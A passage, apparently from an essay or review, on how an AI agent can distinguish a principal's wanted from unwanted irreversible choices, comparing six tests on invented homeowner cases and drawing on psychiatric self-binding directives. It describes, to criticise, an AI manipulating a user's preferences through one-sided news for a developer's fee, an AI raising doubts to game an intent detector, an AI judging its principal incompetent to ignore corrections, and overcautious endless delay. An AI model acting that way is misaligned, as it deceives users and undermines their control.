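To train it, they used 4,138 solutions to programming problems, written by a language model that stood in for a human programmer. They cut each solution at a random point and kept the longest continuation that met their likelihood threshold:

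−log₂(likelihood of the continuation) < η

A low η makes the assistant stop early. The whole continuation must have a likelihood above about 80% when η is 0.32, but only above about 6% when η is 4.

Ellis and colleagues used the stricter threshold in a simulation with 554 problems. A language model again played the programmer and wrote up to ten tokens, or fragments of text, at a time. On average, its success rate was nearly three times as high (a 192% increase) with this assistant as with one that had learned to imitate stretches of code regardless of how predictable they were.

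They also scored the assistants in a way that counts the programmer's effort. A failed program scores 0, and a correct one scores:

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A programmer who reads 1,000 suggested tokens and writes 200 would score about 0.82 for a correct program. Long suggestions therefore lower the score even if the programmer rejects them, much as unnecessary questions lower C in Proposition 8. The new assistant also did best on this measure.

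The study with 18 people used the looser threshold. Each person spent 15 minutes with the trained assistant and 15 with an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, without knowing which was which. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other, and they were about half as long. Most people preferred the trained assistant, though they accepted only 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's. They did not rate its suggestions as significantly more relevant, so its advantage may have been mainly that it interrupted them less.

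All of these tests used competition problems, where a wrong line of code does little harm. Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to agents that act on a person's behalf, whenever the agent can predict what that person would do. But such an agent might act too early even when the step is serious. After two years of hearing about the landowner's house, it could predict with great confidence that she would sign the building contract, so it might sign for her before she had decided to.

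## Formal tests for wanted and unwanted closing of options

An AI that could recognise which options its principal wants to close would seldom need to delay or ask about closing them. Research on option-preserving objectives and on self-binding suggests six tests it might use. The researchers did not try these tests on a common set of cases, so this section makes its own comparison by applying each test's definition to six invented cases.

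### Six cases

In each case, a homeowner gives an order and her AI has to carry out the last step.

1. Considered sale: After a year of thought, she accepts a fair offer for her house and tells the AI to file the papers.
2. Slip: She means to delete a folder of old drafts, but types the name of the folder that holds the only copies of her family photographs.
3. Threat: A man says he will hurt her brother unless she signs the house over to him. She signs and tells the AI to file the transfer.
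4. Induced wish: The AI's developer earns a fee on every sale. For months the AI has shown her only bad news about her house, and she now sincerely wants to sell it.
5. Promise: Her partner will give up a flat and move in if she agrees never to sell without the partner's consent. She tells the AI to register the agreement.
6. Surrender: She tells the AI to take charge of all her money and contracts for life, with no way for her to take the authority back.

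A good test would count the sale and the promise as wanted, and the slip, the threat and the induced wish as unwanted. The AI needn't always refuse the unwanted ones. In the threat case, the man may hurt her brother if the AI won't file the transfer, so it might do better to file the papers and alert the police. But it still shouldn't treat her signature as an ordinary order.

The surrender is more controversial because Nozick would allow it. In the comparison, it counts as a closing of options that the AI should not accept, in line with Mill and Feinberg.

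### Six tests and their verdicts

- Cause: A closing is unwanted if the option would have stayed open had the AI done nothing.
- Values: A closing is wanted if she would have closed different options, or none, had she acted on other values.
- Goal credit: A closing is wanted if it reaches a goal she could hold.
- Likely goals: A closing is wanted if it makes her goals more attainable overall, when the AI weights each goal by how likely it is to be hers.
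- Menus: A closing is wanted if she would pick the smaller menu over the larger one. The ability to make that choice counts as one of her options.
- Procedure: A closing is wanted if she confirms it more than once, knowing what she will lose and free from coercion, perhaps after a delay.

The table shows whether each test counts the closing as wanted.

| Case | Best answer | Cause | Values | Goal credit | Likely goals | Menus | Procedure |
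|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered sale | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slip | No | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | No | No | No |
| Threat | No | No | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | No |
| Induced wish | No | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |
| Promise | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surrender | No | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Depends on which self prevails | Yes (wrong) |

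### Who carries out the last step

The cause test classifies the closing of options as unwanted in all six cases, because no options would close if the AI did nothing. It is therefore right in four cases but wrong about the sale and the promise.

As with the landowner's building contract, the answers change if the homeowner takes the last step and posts the letter herself, although who posts it doesn't affect whether she wants to sell.

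The induced wish is different, because she would not be selling at all if the AI had left her alone. The test must include delayed effects to detect this. Krakovna and colleagues include them by comparing the future in which the AI takes its latest action and then stops acting with the future in which it stops just before that action. Suppose it takes forty gloomy articles to make her sell. After thirty-nine she would still keep the house, so the AI incurs the penalty when it shows her the fortieth. This works only if the AI can predict how she will react.

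### What other owners would have done

In the values test, we imagine owners with many different values in her place. If 70% of them would have turned down the offer, the sale depended on her values and counts as wanted. She also would not have made a promise or given up any authority if she had cared about other things.

The test correctly counts the transfer under threat as unwanted because almost anyone would sign to protect a brother. If only 2% of owners would refuse, the transfer is very weak evidence of what she values. However, 98% of owners might also accept an offer of ten times the market price, and the test would count that sale as unwanted too. It could also miss a milder threat, such as one to publish an embarrassing letter, because many people would refuse to give in.

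*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) defines coercion as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives, which separates the threat from the generous offer. The man making the threat takes away her option of keeping the house and having her brother safe, while the buyer gives her an option she didn't have. To apply this definition, the AI has to know what her alternatives were before the threat or offer.

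An outcome can depend on someone's values and still be the wrong one. A homeowner types a command to delete her drafts and deletes her photographs by mistake. If she had wanted to keep the drafts, she would not have typed the command, and the photographs would have survived. The deletion of the photographs therefore depends on her values, so the test counts it as wanted.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves a general version of this point. Suppose a person has one of two goals and reaches it 90% of the time. The other 10% of attempts end in the same failure whichever goal she had. The outcome reveals 0.9 bits about her goal. If someone rewires the system so that each goal produces the other's outcome, the outcome still reveals 0.9 bits, but she never gets what she wants.

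Harms's formula avoids this by scoring outcomes by the person's values, so it would give an AI a reason to make slips rare. But the AI still can't recognise a particular order as a slip unless it knows something about her values.

### Goals she could have and goals she probably has

The goal-credit test accepts any closing of options if the list of possible goals is long enough. Heitzig and Potham's list is long enough, because every state of the world satisfies at least one goal on it. Even deleting the photographs passes, because it satisfies the goal of having an empty folder.

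Designers could use a shorter list, but then the result depends on what they leave out. If the list includes "live in a flat" and omits "have an empty folder", the sale passes the test and the deletion fails. The induced sale also passes, because it leads to a flat too.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge* suggests that goal credit is better used as a check on many decisions at once. Suppose there are ten possible goals and a typical outcome satisfies three of them. People would then get what they were pursuing 30% of the time by chance. If a system's records show that they got it 90% of the time, their choices are having the effects they intended. The check requires someone to record which goal each person was pursuing. The paper recommends it as a measurement, not as something to train an AI on.

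The likely-goals test brings back the need to infer what the person wants, and the AI has to be very sure of its answer. Suppose the AI considers only two goals, having sold the house and keeping it, and gives the first a weight of w. Filing can happen this month or next, and her monthly discount factor is γ. With ζ at 2, as in Heitzig and Potham's measure, the weighted sums are:

Before filing: w × γ² + (1 − w)

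After filing: w

Filing scores higher when w is above 1/(2 − γ²). This threshold is 84% if γ is 0.9 and 98% if γ is 0.99. The AI has to be surer when the owner is more patient, because she loses less by waiting another month. After hearing her talk about the sale for a year, the AI could plausibly be 99% sure, which is enough for it to file.

The same test can catch the slip if the AI knows how much she values her photographs. Suppose one owner in 1,000 would want to delete such a folder, and each of the others has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ordering the deletion by mistake. Out of a million owners, about 1,000 would give the order on purpose and 999 by accident. The AI should think the order is about equally likely to be deliberate or a mistake, so it holds back. If it knew nothing about the photographs and started out thinking she was as likely as not to want the folder deleted, it would be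 99.9% sure that she meant the order.

More knowledge does not help with the threat. Her most likely goal is to keep her brother safe, and signing is probably the best way to do that, so the transfer passes the test. The induced sale also passes, because she does want to sell. The surrender passes too if the AI is confident it can achieve her goals for her.

The test can even encourage an AI to induce wishes in a person. The weighted sum rises if her goals become easier to satisfy, so the AI gains by steering her towards whatever it can easily provide. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could control how quickly the AI learns and unlearns a person's goals, to place it somewhere between pure empowerment and ordinary assistance. That would limit how much the AI relies on its guesses about her goals, but wouldn't show where those goals came from.

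### Why the values test needs an account of manipulation

To apply the values test to the induced wish, we ask what the homeowner would do if she had different values. She would keep the house, so the sale depends on her values and counts as wanted. The test does not account for the fact that the AI gave her the values she now has.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI as influencing a person's preferences if they develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. By this definition the AI influenced the homeowner, but a good tutor or a therapy chatbot also influences people, so a ban on influence would rule out all of them.

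The main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates this, and the AI loses 100 points. Once he believes the theories, he enjoys them, and the AI earns 100 points for each further theory it shows him. From the third step onwards, an AI that scores each moment by his preferences at that moment gets the highest score by converting him.

That looks like manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. For example, Bob might dislike his first few exercise classes and then come to love them. The mathematics alone may therefore not show which influence is legitimate.

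Harms's formula penalises changes to a person's values. The penalty would also stop the AI from protecting her against someone else's propaganda, because her values would then differ from what they would have been without its help. Harms proposed comparing her values with what they would be if the AI had paused only for a moment. That would let the AI protect her, but it could also let the AI change her values gradually over months, because a one-minute pause would hardly affect them.

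A reader of Harms's essays suggested that each instruction could allow the AI a normal amount of influence. For example, an AI asked to teach philosophy could change someone's mind about as much as philosophy lessons usually do. Harms liked the idea but worried that the AI might use this allowance to make a deal with a propagandist who pays for converts.

Definitions of manipulation differ on whether the method or the purpose matters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as influencing people's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) bases its definition on whether the influence mainly serves the system or its designers at the expense of the user's considered interests.

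The induced sale is manipulation by both definitions, since the AI hid the good news and its developer earned a fee. If the AI had instead hidden the news because it believed she would be happier in a flat, the two definitions would give different results. The definition based on method would still count this as manipulation. That definition seems safer, because the AI can't justify hiding the news by judging what is good for her.

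The word "deliberately" is also a problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several studies found that AI products optimised for engagement can foster dependence and reinforce harmful beliefs. A developer can cause these effects without anyone planning them. An AI trained to increase sales might likewise learn to show bad news without representing this as a plan to mislead. So the test should probably depend on what the homeowner would want if she had seen both sides, regardless of intention.

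There is no established way to tell wanted from unwanted closing of options. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* concludes that current frameworks do not reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation by AI agents.

### Earlier and later selves

The menu test best explains why someone can want to make a promise. The homeowner would rather live with her partner and be unable to sell alone than be free to sell and live by herself. Most measures of options can't rank the smaller menu higher, but under this test the AI also protects her ability to choose it.

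The test also rejects the deletion, because she would never choose a menu without her photographs. But it accepts the transfer, since she prefers losing the house to seeing her brother hurt. It also accepts the induced sale, because the result depends on her present ranking and not on how she came to have it.

Today she prefers a menu on which she can't take the authority back, but in five years she may not. The test can't classify the surrender as wanted or unwanted until its designers decide which preference prevails.

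Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case. For the sake of her health, a woman tells her AI to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. They compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences the AI should satisfy:

| Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | The AI gains by making them easier to satisfy |
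| Those she has at the end | The AI can change her freely along the way |
| Those she had at the start | She may be unable to change her mind |
| Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them |
| Those at each moment, if the AI does not alter their course | The AI may have almost nothing left to do |
| Those at each moment, with an AI that looks one step ahead | It can still influence her for a quick gain, and it plans badly |
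| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set she could come to have | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

The last rule accepts an action only if each of her possible selves would like it at least as much as inaction. This protects her from manipulation, but it also prevents the AI from filing even a well-considered sale of the house if any possible self would regret it.

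Psychiatry has dealt with this conflict in practice. Some people with bipolar disorder know that during mania they are likely to do themselves great damage and refuse treatment. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, explain why it can seem most rational to these people to let others they trust enforce treatment later, even against their will at the time. An advance instruction to do this is called a self-binding directive, or a Ulysses contract.

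A self-binding directive gives a person's earlier wishes priority over her later ones. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that she can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it, and that a representative of the treatment team also signs it. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that few people in the Netherlands complete one and that clinicians rarely use them as a basis for compulsory care.

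Other laws let a person bind her future doctors to withhold treatment but not to provide it. In Germany, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, clinicians must respect an advance refusal of treatment even if the person is under involuntary commitment and the refusal is against her clinical interests. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, also makes valid advance refusals binding but does not provide for advance consent to treatment, as *Interrogating the limits of precedent autonomy* notes.

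A third approach is to consider a person's earlier wishes without making them binding. *Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem* describes how Scotland and the Australian state of Victoria require clinicians to consider a person's advance statement and have ways of recording or explaining any departure from it. England's Mental Health Act 2025 creates duties to help people write similar statements, called advance choice documents. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) cites systematic reviews in which such documents reduced detention rates by up to 25%. A record of what someone wants can therefore be useful even if it isn't binding.

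These laws mostly let the earlier self prevail when the later self can't make the decision, but it is difficult to establish that she can't. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies this as the main concern, because the directive is most useful early in an episode, when the patient's capacity may still be intact. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* goes further and says that people usually intend these contracts to apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent.

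An AI should not judge whether its own principal is competent. If it could declare her incompetent whenever she contradicted an earlier instruction, it could ignore any correction. Her latest order to stop or change the AI should therefore prevail, and someone else should decide whether she has lost the capacity to give it.

We can't use capacity to decide whether she should keep the promise to her partner, because she is competent both when she makes it and when she regrets it. Her earlier self should prevail because her partner gave up a flat relying on the promise. Nobody similarly needs the surrender to be permanent, so her later self should be able to end it.

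### What confirmation can and can't catch

The procedure test works well when the homeowner is about to delete the only copies of her photographs by mistake. If the AI tells her this, she will notice the mistake, unless she approves requests out of habit.

Asking on separate days also filters out passing impulses. If she has an impulse to sell on 10% of days, independently from day to day, she would confirm it on three separate days only once in 1,000 attempts. A settled wish that she would confirm on 95% of days would pass all three checks 86% of the time.

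A delay separates lasting wishes from brief ones, but a lasting wish may not be free. The man can keep threatening her brother until she has answered every question. The transfer fails the test only because the test's definition requires her to be free from coercion, so someone has to discover the threat, perhaps by speaking to her alone. The induced wish will pass however often the AI asks, especially if the AI also supplies the information she relies on. The surrender also passes if she is sincere.

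The promise needs a procedure that ends. If the homeowner could withdraw her consent at any time, her partner would be unwise to give up the flat. A week to reconsider before the agreement takes effect would protect her without making the promise worthless.

The Mental Capacity Act sets stricter requirements when the stakes are higher. Someone who refuses treatment in advance must be an adult with the capacity to decide, and must specify the treatment and the circumstances. If the treatment would keep her alive, she must also put the refusal in writing, have it signed and witnessed, and state that it applies even if her life is at risk. An AI could ask for similar care before an irreversible step and carry out routine orders immediately.

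### Detecting that someone means to commit

In the debate about Cannell's essay, Zhao doubted that an AI could protect a person's options and then switch to helping her once a separate module detected that she meant to commit.

One problem is how sure the module should be. Let p be the probability that she means to commit, L the loss if the AI helps when she doesn't mean it, and D the loss if it holds back when she does. Helping is better when:

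p > L / (L + D)

If losing the photographs would be 100 times worse than answering a needless question, p has to be above 99%. If a buyer is about to leave and a mistaken sale would be twice as bad as a lost one, 67% is enough. The module therefore needs an estimate of how much each mistake would matter to her, which again requires some knowledge of what she wants.

Even a perfect detector of the intention to commit would solve only part of the problem, because the slip is the only one of the six cases that lacks this intention. The homeowner intends to commit when she signs because the man threatens her brother, when she sells after months of bad news, and when she gives the AI permanent authority.

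The AI might also interfere with the detector. In protective mode, the AI scores higher the longer her options stay open, so it has an incentive to make her seem undecided, for example by asking questions that raise doubts. Designers would have to prevent the AI from influencing the detector, as Carey proposed for shutdown commands.

### The wish to die

The hardest case in that debate was suicide. A commenter imagined someone who decides, after 500 years of a rich life, she doesn't want to go on, and asked what an AI designed to empower her would do. Death closes every option, and Cannell agreed that such an AI would never want her to give up.

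Cannell saw it as a point in favour of empowerment that an empowering AI would prevent suicide, because any AI that served people's deeper interests would do the same. Cannell's example was a man who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour. Before the tumour he would have wanted protection, and once he had it he would probably accept a cure. Zhao was worried about a person whose suffering keeps growing while the AI leaves no way out.

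The man with the tumour resembles a patient with a self-binding directive, because illness has changed his judgement and there is a strong case for following his earlier wishes. That reasoning doesn't apply to the commenter's case, in which nobody is ill. But Cannell also argued that most people who want to die would choose to live without their suffering if they could. This is a good reason for an AI to attend to the suffering, which a count of options leaves out.

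The tests can't settle how an AI should respond to a wish to die. The values, menu and procedure tests could all count a lasting wish as wanted, but an AI can't reliably distinguish one from a crisis that will pass. Because a mistake would be irreversible, an AI should not treat the wish as a commitment to carry out. It should take the person seriously, stay in the conversation, and help her reach a crisis line, a doctor or someone she trusts.

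If a patient has validly refused life-sustaining treatment in advance, an AI that obstructed that refusal in order to keep her options open would be overriding a legally protected decision.

### Combining the tests

No single test handles all six cases, but a few checks can cover most of them between them. The cause test works best as a limit on interference: if the homeowner takes the last step herself, the AI may warn her but should not stop her. If she asks the AI to act, different information settles each case:

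| Case | What settles it | What the AI needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Considered sale | She confirms once, and her choice determines the result | What she will lose, and that she understands it |
| Slip | She sees the consequence before it happens | Which files have no other copy |
| Threat | Someone has removed an acceptable alternative | What her alternatives were, from a private conversation |
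| Induced wish | She hears both sides from another adviser | What the AI has shown her and who gains from the sale |
| Promise | Another person will rely on it | Its terms, and when her time to reconsider ends |
| Surrender | The AI accepts only authority that she can take back | Whether she can really end the arrangement |

This combination doesn't require a full account of what she wants. The AI can use its guesses about her goals to decide when to ask a question, without using them to decide whether to obey. It does need a record of its own influence and access to people who can check it. Somebody other than the developer should hold this record, because the developer earns a fee on every sale and so has a reason to keep a poor one. The London health trust that Namasaba and colleagues studied took a similar precaution when it recruited independent professionals to help patients write their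 advance choice documents.

Some errors would remain. If the homeowner hides the threat out of fear for her brother, the AI will probably file the transfer, and a court may have to undo it. An adviser who first hears about the sale after months of one-sided news may also not be able to tell what she would otherwise have wanted.

The checks also need a fixed limit. Without one, an AI that still adds up her open options could always find a reason to consult one more adviser or wait one more week, and she would be no closer to selling her house.
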